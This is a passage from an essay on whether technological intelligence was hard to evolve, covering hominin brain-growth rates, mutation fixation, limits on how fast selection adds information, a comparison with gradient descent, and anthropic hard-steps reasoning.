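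Gottlieb (2002) lists Tryon's rats among many successful breeding experiments on behaviour, including others on aggression, mating speed and liking for alcohol. Gottlieb concludes that people can breed for any behavioural trait "once that trait has surfaced". Selection can quickly make such a trait more common or more pronounced, but the experiments don't measure how long the trait took to surface.

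### How fast the human brain grew

The breeder's equation can also help us judge how strongly selection favoured larger brains in our ancestors. Brain volume rose from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, to between 1,350 and 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. It therefore roughly tripled in three million years, or 120,000 generations of 25 years.

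A tripling is a change of about 1.1 on a natural logarithmic scale, which is the right scale for comparing proportions. If one standard deviation is about 10 percent of brain size, or 0.1 on that scale, brains grew by about 11 standard deviations. Over 120,000 generations, that is roughly one ten-thousandth of a standard deviation per generation.

The fossil evidence supports these inputs. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies covering 233 skulls and 3.19 million years. Brain weight had a standard deviation of 10 percent in one sample of 906 modern people and 9 percent in another of 1,656. Gingerich's trend line implies that brain size slightly more than tripled, growing by about 13.3 standard deviations over 127,600 generations, but the average rate is again about one ten-thousandth of a standard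 deviation per generation.

With a heritability of one half, the breeder's equation gives a selection differential of only about 0.0002 standard deviations. This means a hominin whose brain was one standard deviation larger than average had about 0.02 percent more surviving offspring, after accounting for the drawbacks of a larger brain. Brains would have grown by the same amount if the smallest-brained individual in every 20,000 had no children and brain size made no other difference to reproduction. If heritability was higher, the required selection would be weaker.

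The guppies changed far faster. The table assumes that the large-brained and small-brained lines contributed equally to the 9 percent gap between them.

| | Growth in brain size per generation | Generations needed to triple at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large-brained guppies, first two generations | about 2.2% | about 50 |
| Hominins, average over 3.19 million years | about 0.001% | about 106,000 |
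| Hominins, if all growth came in the two main growth phases | about 0.003% | about 39,000 |

Guppies are unlikely to triple their brain size in 50 generations, since their response to selection already seems to have slowed. The comparison with hominins is also imperfect because the guppy figure is adjusted for body size and the hominin figures are not. But the rates differ by a factor of about 2,000, so even large corrections would leave a wide gap.

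Larger bodies account for some of the growth in hominin brains. Russell Lande estimated in 1979 that the genetic correlation between brain and body size in primates, which measures how far the same genes influence both traits, was about 0.2 (reported in Grabowski 2016). If both traits are equally heritable, selection that enlarges the body by one standard deviation also enlarges the brain by about 0.2 standard deviations. So if hominin bodies grew by three standard deviations, that would explain only about 0.6 of the 11 to 13 standard deviations by which brains grew.

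Chance could have contributed too. Without selection, a trait drifts because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. The typical drift, in standard deviations, is √(heritability × generations / effective population size), where effective population size is roughly the number of individuals that breed. For 120,000 generations and 10,000 breeding individuals, that is about 2.4, far too little to explain the growth. For 1,000 individuals, it is about 7.7, which would be a substantial part of the growth. But drift is as likely to shrink brains as to enlarge them, and selection against the high energy use of larger brains would have opposed any growth by chance.

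### What the slow average means

The most natural conclusion is that for most of this period, a slightly larger brain brought little advantage. If the advantage had been large and steady, brains with normal heritable variation would have grown far faster. There is also no clear sign that our ancestors had run out of variation. *The evolution of human intelligence and the coefficient of additive genetic variance* (Miller and Penke, 2007) notes that human intelligence is still highly heritable and genetically correlated with brain size, although long selection for both should have used up much of the variation. This is evidence, from the one lineage that developed technology, for the explanation that small gains in intelligence brought little benefit.

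However, an average can hide periods of strong selection. Gingerich found two phases of growth, one from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and the other from about 0.7 million to about 10,000 years ago. There was little net growth from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago or between the two phases, and there was a slight decline after the second. Even if all the growth took place in these two phases, the rate was only about 0.0003 standard deviations per generation.

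Much faster changes may have occurred and cancelled each other out. Gingerich estimates that the typical change per generation was 0.15 standard deviations, more than a thousand times the long-term average and almost exactly the median in field studies of living species. This estimate is less certain than the long-term average because two skulls from the same population typically differ by about one standard deviation even without evolution, and such differences can look like rapid change when fossils are few. When Gingerich grouped the fossils into periods of 100,000 years, the estimate fell to 0.009, and smoothing reduced it to 0.003.

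If brain size really did fluctuate, selection may have been strong in both directions, keeping brains near the best size for the conditions of the time. The long-term growth rate would then reflect how slowly that best size increased. It could have increased because food became richer or tools more useful, which would fit the view that larger brains brought little benefit. It could also have increased because rare improvements in the brain's wiring made extra tissue more valuable. Selection would then look just as weak on average, but the delay would have come from finding better wiring, which is a design problem. The growth rate is consistent with both explanations.

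Palaeontologists also disagree about how gradually brains grew. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that brains grew mainly within species, and faster in more recent lineages. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues instead that we would not expect the long pauses if processes within species had driven the trend. The answer depends partly on which fossils belong to the same species, a question Gingerich avoided by treating the fossils as one broad lineage. Steady growth within species would suggest that small improvements were usually available, although it would be evidence mainly about brain size.

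Size is a poor measure of how a brain is organised. *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, no larger than that of *Australopithecus*. Either its brain was organised differently or those tools required a smaller brain than we might suppose. We learn little about how hard it is to reorganise a brain by breeding guppies for heavier ones.

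The experiments were also too short and too small to show much about how new designs evolve. A guppy line with 30 breeding pairs has only 240 parents in four generations, so nearly all the response to selection must have come from gene variants the founders already carried. Even the flies' two dozen generations were far too few to test whether selection can build a new ability from a long series of mutations.

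One study suggests that more flexible kinds of learning may lack the genetic variation that breeding needs. In *Basic reversal-learning capacity in flies suggests rudiments of complex cognition*, Foley, Marjoram and Nuzhdin (2017) repeatedly switched which cue came with a reward. The flies learned faster with practice, but the researchers detected no genetic variation in the size of this improvement. If there is none, breeding could not improve this ability until new mutations arose. The variation could be missing because improvements are hard to find, or because past selection has already spread the best version available to flies through the whole population.

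*Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* (2025) presents a theory that many differences between animals are adjustments to learning mechanisms they share, such as how quickly an association strengthens and how long it lasts. Rats, for example, readily connect a stomach upset with a taste but not with a light or a sound. If advanced abilities also come mainly from such adjustments, the breeding experiments are a better guide to how those abilities evolved than their short duration suggests.

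Nobody has bred animals for technological intelligence to test how hard it is to produce. Two dozen generations take about a year in fruit flies but would take about 600 years in chimpanzees. Even a successful experiment on chimpanzees would not show how hard intelligence is to produce from scratch, because it would start with a brain that had already evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

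## How natural selection searches, and how that differs from training a machine

The breeding experiments mainly reshuffled gene variants that the animals already had. Natural selection also needs new mutations to build something as new as a human mind, and most new mutations disappear, including most of the useful ones. If natural selection had searched thoroughly and found intelligence only once, good designs for it would probably be scarce, but a poor search could easily miss designs that are plentiful.

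### How a new mutation spreads

Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 1 percent more surviving offspring than other individuals, which biologists write as *s* = 0.01. It starts as one copy in one animal, which may die young or pass on its other copy of the gene instead. If the population stays the same size and offspring numbers vary at random, about 37 percent of new mutations disappear within a generation. Even highly beneficial ones run a significant risk of this, according to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*.

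Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, explains how the geneticists R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane approached a mutation's chance of surviving in the long run, *P*. A mutation dies out only if every copy of it in the next generation founds a line that also dies out. This condition gives the equation:

*1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P)*

For small advantages, the solution is close to *P* = 2*s*. A mutation with a 1 percent advantage therefore has about a 2 percent chance of spreading, and otherwise disappears. Even a mutation with a 10 percent advantage, which is very large, disappears about 80 percent of the time. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, in which the chance is 2*s* divided by the variance in offspring number. A species in which a few individuals produce most of the young therefore loses even more of its good mutations.

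Once a mutation is common, luck matters much less, and the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation. A population of *N* animals has 2*N* copies of each gene, so the ratio has to rise from about 1 in 2*N* to about 2*N* to 1. That takes roughly:

*generations = (2/s) × ln(2N)*

With *s* = 0.01 and *N* = 10,000, this is about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years for an animal with a generation time of 25 years. *Sweeps in time* uses 2 ln(2*Ns*)/*s*, which gives about 1,060 generations. This estimate is lower because the mutations that survive are mostly those that happened to multiply quickly at the start. The time can vary considerably even in very large populations, as *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* points out.

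A mutation can take much longer to arise than to spread. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky assumes one copying error per 100 million DNA letters per generation. At that rate, a population of 10,000 produces a mutation at a given letter about once in 5,000 generations. If only one in 50 of these mutations survives, the population would wait about 250,000 generations for one that does. A population of a million would wait about 2,500. The wait is also shorter if different mutations can solve the same problem. Charlesworth's example is malaria, to which human populations have evolved resistance through many different genetic changes.

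### When luck outweighs the advantage

A useless mutation can also spread to the whole population by chance. Each gene copy is equally likely to do this, so the probability is 1 in 2*N*. *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives a formula for a mutation that does affect fitness. When the effect is small, the formula implies that the mutation spreads more often than a useless one by a factor of:

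*4Ns ÷ (1 − e^(−4Ns))*

In this formula the population size appears only multiplied by the advantage, as the University of Utah's *Adaptive fixations* (2024) emphasises. A tiny advantage can therefore matter in a large population and have almost no effect in a small one. The table shows this for mutations that change the number of surviving offspring by 0.01 percent.

| Population | Helpful mutation, compared with a useless one | Harmful mutation, compared with a useless one |
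|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | spreads 1.2 times as often | spreads 0.8 times as often |
| 10,000 | 4 times | 0.07 times |
| 1,000,000 | 400 times | practically never |

In very small populations, selection barely favors helpful mutations over harmful ones. Selection can refine a trait only until the remaining improvements are too small to outweigh chance, a limit biologists call the drift barrier. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* applies this idea to how accurately organisms copy their DNA.

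The barrier may also have mattered for brains. Selection on hominin brain size is estimated to have averaged 0.02 percent more offspring per standard deviation. A mutation that enlarged the brain by a tenth of a standard deviation would therefore have had an advantage of 0.002 percent. In a population of 10,000, it would have spread only about one and a half times as often as one with no effect on reproduction.

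### How much information selection can add

Several biologists have tried to calculate how quickly selection can add useful information to a species' genes. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961) measured information by how unlikely a result would be by chance. If chance alone would produce a variant one time in 1,024, and selection spreads that variant to the whole species, selection adds 10 bits, because 1,024 is two to the power of ten.

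Selection replaces one genetic variant with another when carriers of the old one leave fewer offspring. Kimura showed that the information gained is proportional to this loss of fitness. At the loss he thought typical, the gain is about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals might have accumulated about 100 million bits, or 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

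Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first published in 1995. He counts only information that appears in the body or behaviour. For example, a species gains one bit when it goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue. If each pair has *n* offspring, the long-term gain is at most about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. This limit covers all traits combined, so Worden expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. Over two million years, or 80,000 human generations, that is less than 10 kilobytes. He concludes that human brains contain very little new design information compared with what mammalian brains already had.

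If Worden is right, technological intelligence needed only a small addition to complex animal cognition. But a design that takes few bits to describe can still be very hard to find. The ten-letter password contains only 47 bits, yet a blind guesser needs about 70 trillion attempts to find it.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and the less fit half dies. If *G* is 10,000 and the genomes start out random, they have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so removing the worse half raises the average by about 40. Without sex, the descendants of the best few genomes soon take over, and the population then gains only about one bit per generation. With sex, each child receives a new mixture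 of its parents' genes, which restores much of the variation, and the gain per generation can remain on the order of the square root of *G*. For 100 million bits, that is roughly 10,000 bits per generation instead of one. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives the same square-root rule for selection that removes everyone below a cut-off.

MacKay assumed that fitness is a sum of separate contributions from genes, which Worden calls absurd. A protein's shape depends on how its parts fit together, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing. In the brain, one type of nerve cell may have to connect to a second type but not a third. In such cases fitness is closer to a product than a sum, since one factor of zero makes the whole product zero. MacKay also assumed that good versions of genes were already available, although finding them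 may take many generations.

Worden's objection is strong for a new organ whose parts are useless separately, but weaker for traits such as height, which many genes each influence slightly. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) note that genetic studies often find this pattern, and they prove a more general limit on how fast selection can accumulate information. Their limit depends on the variation in fitness multiplied by the population size. Kimura's and Worden's limits apply when selection on individual genes is strong. When it is weak, the maximum rate is higher by a factor of about the population size, because selection can shift thousands of genes slightly at the same time. In one simulation, selection maintained only about 0.09 bits in each of 1,000 genes, but 88 bits altogether.

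For a population of 10,000 with modest variation in fitness, Hledík and colleagues' limit allows about 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome. They doubt this happened, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains.

Simulations have also cast doubt on the older limits. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky used the three-bit figure for parents with sixteen children and tried to calculate how much information a species could preserve despite harmful mutations. He later added that a simple simulation of a sexual population did not match his result. A second programmer found that the amount a species could preserve scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so a rate ten times lower allowed a hundred times as much information.

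However, sex does not speed up evolution in every model. In the model in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025), a child's genetic value is the average of its parents' values plus random variation, and asexual populations always evolve faster than sexual ones. The estimates therefore range from less than one bit per generation to thousands, depending on how genes combine and how selection acts on them. We cannot tell from these estimates whether evolution was too slow to find intelligence more often.

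### Designs that are hard to reach in small steps

Many complicated organs have parts that depend on one another. Yudkowsky considers a mutation B that gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to animals that also have mutation A. While 1 percent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 percent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 percent. B therefore usually spreads only after A is common. If each stage takes a thousand generations, a complex adaptation can take millions of years, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

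The stages can overlap, though. Once half the population has A, B has half its full advantage. B may also be present already, by chance or because it once did something else, and sexual reproduction can combine the two in one organism. Yudkowsky's sum is therefore best read as the time needed when each part is new and has no other use.

At a local optimum, even the first step toward a better design is harmful. The nerve to a giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up. In the fish that giraffes descend from, the corresponding nerve took a fairly direct route behind a gill artery. As necks lengthened, a slightly longer nerve did little harm at each stage, while moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required rearranging the embryo.

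Suppose a better design needs two mutations, and the first alone reduces fitness by 1 percent. In a population of 10,000, that first mutation has practically no chance of spreading to every member. In a population of 100, it does so about once in every 2,700 times it arises. The chance events that prevent small populations from refining a design can therefore help them escape a local optimum.

A large population can also produce both mutations if the second occurs in a carrier of the first before the first dies out. A mutation with a 1 percent disadvantage leaves about 100 copies on average before it disappears. At the mutation rate Yudkowsky uses, a population of 10,000 would produce the pair this way about once in five billion generations. A population a million times larger, which many microbes have, would produce it about once in 5,000 generations.

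### Constraints that engineers avoid

Every one of our ancestors had to survive long enough to reproduce, but engineers can keep a prototype for years even if it does nothing useful, as long as someone funds it.

Animals also have to grow from a single cell. Their genes are more like instructions that cells follow as they divide, move and form connections than a drawing of the finished brain. Many genes work in several parts of the body, so a mutation that improves a brain region may damage the heart or the gut. The embryo has to stay alive at every stage of the brain's development. An engineer, by contrast, can replace one component of a machine without changing the others.

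An animal has to grow and run its brain on the food it can get. This limits both the size of the brain and the designs that selection can try. A new type of nerve tissue that needed a fifth more energy would have to provide a benefit that offset this almost immediately, even if later mutations would have made the tissue very efficient. AI developers can train an inefficient version first and make it more efficient later.

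Finally, animals have to keep working while selection changes them. The heart, for example, has to keep pumping in every generation while the blood vessels are rearranged. Engineers can switch a machine off, take it apart and put it back together differently. They can also copy a successful part from another machine, whereas foxes can't copy a better venom that evolves in snakes.

### Following the slope

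Most modern AI systems consist of neural networks, which developers train by gradient descent. A network contains a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers choose an objective, such as predicting the next word in a text, and measure the network's error. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent adjusts them all accordingly:

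*new value = old value − step size × slope of the error for that parameter*

Calculating the slope of the error for every parameter takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. If developers tested each parameter separately, a network with a billion parameters would need about a billion tests for one step. Random changes would be little better. A small random step in a network with *d* parameters typically changes the error by only 1/√*d* as much as an equally long step straight downhill, and half the time it makes the error worse. For a billion parameters, that fraction is about one in 32,000.

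Gradient descent also provides feedback far more often than natural selection does. A language model receives a correction for every word it predicts in training. An animal contributes to natural selection mainly through the number of offspring it leaves, which depends partly on weather, disease and luck. What it learned about finding food does not enter its genes, so its young have to learn it again, alone or from others.

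The difference is smaller in a sexual population than these comparisons suggest. Many gene variants become more or less common at once, each according to its average effect on fitness, so the population also moves roughly in the direction of higher fitness. But selection can move the population only in directions in which its members already differ, and only slowly if they differ little, whereas gradient descent can change any parameter at any time.

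Like natural selection, gradient descent has no foresight. It moves in small steps and can stall before it reaches the best solution. Researchers have to judge whether the network has the wrong structure or the objective was badly chosen, and they can accept worse results for a while because they expect a new approach to work better later. Machine training has an advantage over evolution because it combines an efficient training method with people who can change what they are training.

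### What evolution had in its favour

Evolution ran an enormous number of trials in parallel, across millions of species. Hannun notes that evolution took about a billion times as long to produce the human genome as a child takes to become remarkably intelligent, and argues that researchers put too little computation into the equivalent of evolution. But bacteria and other microbes account for most of the trials. Large animals have much smaller populations, so the search was weakest in the lineages that had large brains.

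Natural selection also acted on how well animals survived and reproduced in the real world. A developer's objective may leave out something important, and a trained system can then score well without having the ability the developer wanted. An animal hunted by a predator has to actually escape. Survival is still an imperfect measure of a good design, because some animals survive by luck. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* models this as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes unreliable once people or processes select for it. In the model, sexually reproducing populations stop adapting if luck plays too large a part.

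Researchers may reject a good approach because their theories imply it cannot work. Evolution had no theories, so it could not rule out an approach for that reason. Hannun warns that researchers tend to follow trends and improve existing models, and can get stuck at local optima of their own. Each assumption they build into a system may also be wrong and limit what the system can become.

Hannun found in 2021 that evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection, had brought only limited improvements to machine learning, and that human-led design usually did better. One possible reason is that programmers normally fix how a candidate's code determines its design, how candidates reproduce and what counts as success, all of which evolved in nature.

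### Evolution as a form of learning

In their 2016 paper *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry similarly argued that selection on how genes regulate one another resembles learning in a neural network. If two traits have often been useful together, selection strengthens the genetic links that make them appear together. A later mutation may then change them together, for example by lengthening a limb's bones, muscles and blood vessels. Mutations still occur without regard to what the animal needs, but their effects on the body reflect what worked in the past. A species can also produce a useful combination of traits that none of its ancestors had, just as a trained network can respond correctly to a case outside its training data.

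If this happens widely, natural selection searches better than simple models of random mutation imply. The rarity of technological intelligence is then somewhat stronger evidence that intelligence is hard to design. The effect should be greatest where the new problem resembles old ones. Nobody knows whether technological intelligence resembled anything that selection had favoured before.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had already treated evolution as a restricted kind of learning in *Evolvability* (2009). In his model, an organism has a rule for responding to signals from its surroundings, and its fitness depends on how often the response is right. Each generation contains a limited number of variants of the rule, and those that do better survive. Valiant asked which rules could evolve without the population or the number of generations growing exponentially with the number of signals.

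If signals occur at random, a rule such as "respond only when A, C and F are all present" can evolve, because partly correct versions do better than wrong ones. But a rule such as "respond when an odd number of A, C and F are present" cannot evolve efficiently once there are many signals to choose from. Any version that uses the wrong set of signals is right exactly half the time, even if only one signal is wrong, so selection has no partial success to reward. An engineer who can examine individual cases can easily find the right set by solving simple equations, using not many more cases than there are signals. Gradient descent also struggles with this problem, for much the same reason, so the engineer's advantage comes from knowing what kind of problem it is.

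In *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), Artem Kaznatcheev showed that selection can fail to reach the best design even when no local optimum blocks it. Every mutation on the path there may be an improvement, but the length of the path may grow exponentially with the number of genes. If each extra gene doubled the length, 40 genes would make a path of about a trillion steps. Populations on such a path could keep improving for billions of years without reaching the best design. Kaznatcheev also showed that in the hardest cases no efficient process can reach even a local optimum, if a standard conjecture in computer science is true.

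That conclusion also applies to engineers if they have to solve the same problem. But it concerns the hardest cases, and nobody has shown that designing a brain is one of them. Engineers don't need to reach an optimum either, and they can often replace a hard problem with an easier one by changing the parts, the objective or the training data.

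## What timing and repeated origins show once selection effects are allowed for

We cannot yet tell from theory whether natural selection needed luck to produce technological intelligence, so some writers look for evidence in the history of life. They study how long its main stages took and which of them happened more than once. They have to interpret this evidence carefully, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved.

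Every civilisation that studies its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether that happens on one in ten planets with life or on one in 10^1000, as in Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario. This observation selection effect also applies to everything else our evolution depended on, such as the origin of life and the first nervous systems.

Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so it is informative that ours has them. Suppose one theory implies that 1 percent of planets with civilisations have animals with sonar, and another implies that 90 percent do. Finding a bat should multiply the odds in favour of the second theory by 90. Our own existence does not support the view that intelligence is common in the same way.

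### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this and discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

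Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Here that could be everyone God created. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was only 1 in 100. So heads is now 100 times as likely as tails.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails would create 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Your low room number then favours heads by the same factor, and the two effects cancel out.

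| | Chance of heads before you see your room number | Chance of heads once you know it is 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling alone | 50% | 99% |
| Self-Sampling with Self-Indication | 1% | 50% |

The choice makes an enormous difference to estimates of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Suppose we initially give equal probability to an easy scenario, in which intelligence has a one in ten chance of evolving, and a hard one, in which the chance is one in 10^1000. The Self-Indication Assumption makes the easy scenario 10^999 times as likely as the hard one, because it contains that many times more observers like us. Even if evidence from fossils and genes favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, the easy one would still be about 10^975 times as likely.

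However, the Self-Indication Assumption does not favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably everywhere, few observers would find themselves, as we do, on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of other civilisations. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under this assumption, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as in Hard Intelligence.

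Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence need not favour either scenario. If the reference class consists of intelligent beings that evolved, all its members live on planets where intelligence evolved, whatever the odds of that were. We would have to judge those odds from other evidence.

This reasoning requires a universe large enough for intelligence to arise somewhere even at the worse odds. The observable universe has on the order of 10^22 stars. If nothing existed beyond it, intelligence with odds of one in 10^1000 would almost certainly never arise, so our existence would be strong evidence against those odds. The most extreme versions of the view that intelligence is hard to evolve therefore require an infinite or unimaginably large universe, which cosmologists have not ruled out.

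A common objection to the Self-Indication Assumption is that it makes us far too confident about the universe before we have looked at it. Shulman and Bostrom note that, under this assumption, anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) add that the assumption can support any bizarre theory with enough observers, such as one in which every planet has a vast number of copies on "other planes".

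The Self-Sampling Assumption does not determine which reference class to use. Suppose we count every animal with a brain instead of only intelligent beings. If technological intelligence is common, a reasonable share of these animals belong to technological species, but if it is extremely rare, almost none do. Finding that we are human would then be strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The conclusion therefore depends on the reference class, and people disagree about which class is right.

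Someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption hardly needs the evolutionary record to conclude that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, so the rest of the evidence matters mainly to people who reject that assumption.

### Carter's coincidence and Hanson's locks

In 1983 Brandon Carter pointed out that the time human intelligence took to evolve is within a factor of about two of the time the Sun will keep Earth habitable. He saw no reason for the two periods to be similar, since one depends on biology and the other on the physics of stars.

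Carter considered how long intelligence typically takes to evolve on a planet like ours. If it usually took far less time than the planet stayed habitable, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about the same time, that would be an unexplained coincidence. If it usually took far longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would have to do so before they became uninhabitable, often late in that period. Carter thought this last possibility the most likely. He concluded that our evolution must have included one or more hard steps, which are transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than a planet stays habitable.

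In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson explained how such steps would look to the survivors. In his example, people have one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. On average the locks take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, and we hear only from those who succeed.

People who open all five locks in time spend about their usual time on the two easiest, but they average only 12 to 14 minutes on each of the other three and have about 14 minutes left at the end. Anyone who took longer on a hard lock ran out of time, so they are not among the successes we see. Shulman and Bostrom add that even if one lock normally took a million years, successful people would still average about the same time on it. So we cannot tell how hard a step was from how long it took on Earth.

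We can learn something about the number of hard steps, though. Suppose a hard step has a small, constant chance *a* of happening in each billion years. The chance that it happens within *t* billion years is then about *a* × *t*. If *n* such steps have to happen in order, the chance that they are all complete by time *t* is about:

*(a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ) × tⁿ ÷ n!*

To find what share of the successful planets finish by time *t*, we divide this by the same expression for the whole habitable period, *T*. The difficulties cancel out and leave:

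*chance of finishing by time t = (t/T)ⁿ*

If Earth became habitable 4.4 billion years ago and has 1.1 billion habitable years left, *T* is 5.5 billion years and *t*/*T* is 0.8. Of the planets that produce intelligence, 51 percent would do so as early as Earth did if there were three hard steps, and 21 percent if there were seven.

Recent climate models suggest that Earth will stay habitable for longer, which makes our arrival look earlier within the habitable period. As the Sun brightens, rocks should absorb more carbon dioxide, and researchers long expected this to starve plants in about a billion years. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, found that land plants could survive for 1.6 to 1.86 billion years if rocks respond only weakly to temperature. They noted that this may imply fewer hard steps. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026),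 in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a more detailed climate model and also found a limit of about 1.8 billion years.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successes this early, if 1.1 billion years remain | Share of successes this early, if 1.8 billion years remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 71% |
| 3 | 51% | 36% |
| 7 | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 7% | 2% |

The longer estimate is uncertain. In *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025) found that chemical reactions on the seafloor could shorten the future lifespan, though it would probably still exceed a billion years.

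The time left over also gives a rough estimate of the number of steps. On successful planets, the hard steps and the time left at the end each average *T*/(*n* + 1). A remainder of 1.1 billion years out of 5.5 points to four hard steps, and 1.8 out of 6.2 to two or three. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) made a similar calculation from how soon life appeared, about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and got 12.5 steps. They settled on a middle estimate of at least six. A single interval can easily be much longer or shorter than average, so none of these estimates is precise.

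Hanson and colleagues point out that researchers introduced the same model in 1953 to explain cancer, which usually requires a cell to acquire six or seven unlikely mutations. Hardly any cell acquires them all in a lifetime, but a person has about 30 trillion cells, so about 40 percent of people develop cancer. The risk rises with age roughly as the model predicts. However, cancer researchers can compare millions of patients, while we have data from only one planet for the evolution of intelligence.

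Sagan's point that there are many possible routes to intelligence does not undermine the reasoning about timing, although allowing for many branching routes makes success more likely overall. Aldous (2012), in *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events*, argued mathematically that the point has "no force" as an objection to a model that describes only one route.

### How many hard steps could be recent?

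Engineers don't need to repeat most of the evolutionary steps that people have proposed as extremely improbable. The most common candidate, according to *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026), is the origin of eukaryotes, organisms such as plants and animals whose cells have a nucleus. Even if that took extraordinary luck, it wouldn't be an obstacle for engineers, who already have computers. Whether there were hard steps after the first nervous systems matters more for AI.

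Among successful planets, the times of the hard steps are like points chosen at random from the habitable period. If the last step is the one to technological intelligence, the others are equally likely to fall anywhere in the 4.4 billion years before it. The roughly 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated make up only 0.14 percent of that time. Even with seven hard steps, the chance that any of the other six fell in this period is about 0.8 percent.

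| Period before the present | Chance of another hard step in it, if there were three in all | Chance of another hard step in it, if there were seven in all |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million years, since the split from chimpanzees | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 70 million years, roughly since the first primates | 3% | 9% |
| 560 million years, since our last common ancestor with octopuses | 24% | 56% |

So two hard steps since the split from chimpanzees are very unlikely, but one is entirely possible, because we measure these periods back from ourselves and observers appear soon after the last hard step, whenever it happens. If the last step was a lucky change in the brains of some ape, any resulting civilisation would find that change in its recent past. Carter suggested two candidates for hard steps, the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

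Hanson argued in *Two Types of Future Filters* that there had probably been no such step in the past half billion years, because the typical gap between steps should be about as long as the 1.5 billion years he thought Earth had left. This reasoning is fair for the steps before the last one, if there were only a few. But the last step can be arbitrarily recent, and it is the one most likely to concern the mind.

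The model is most useful as evidence against the idea that luck helped our ancestors' brains evolve at every stage. If human intelligence had taken 100 hard steps to evolve, only about one in five billion of the planets that evolved it would have done so as early as Earth, even if Earth had just 1.1 billion habitable years left. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects could not have uniformly sped up the evolution of intelligence through hundreds or thousands of lucky breaks. Ordinary evolution must have been enough between a few hard steps.

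But this limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A step with a one-in-a-million chance would look the same in the fossil record as one with a chance of one in 10^1000. A step can also be hard because the right circumstances, such as an ape in need of a new way of life, rarely arise. Its rarity would then be little evidence of how hard it is to engineer. A step that does not count as hard could still be a huge problem for engineers, since evolution may have needed several hundred million years for it.

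The model cannot detect the dead ends that Shulman and Bostrom describe, in which an early type of nervous system prevents a better one from evolving. If nervous systems evolve quickly but only one type in a million can develop into a human-level brain, most planets would get stuck almost at once. The rest would produce intelligence at the normal pace, so their timing would not show how rare they are.

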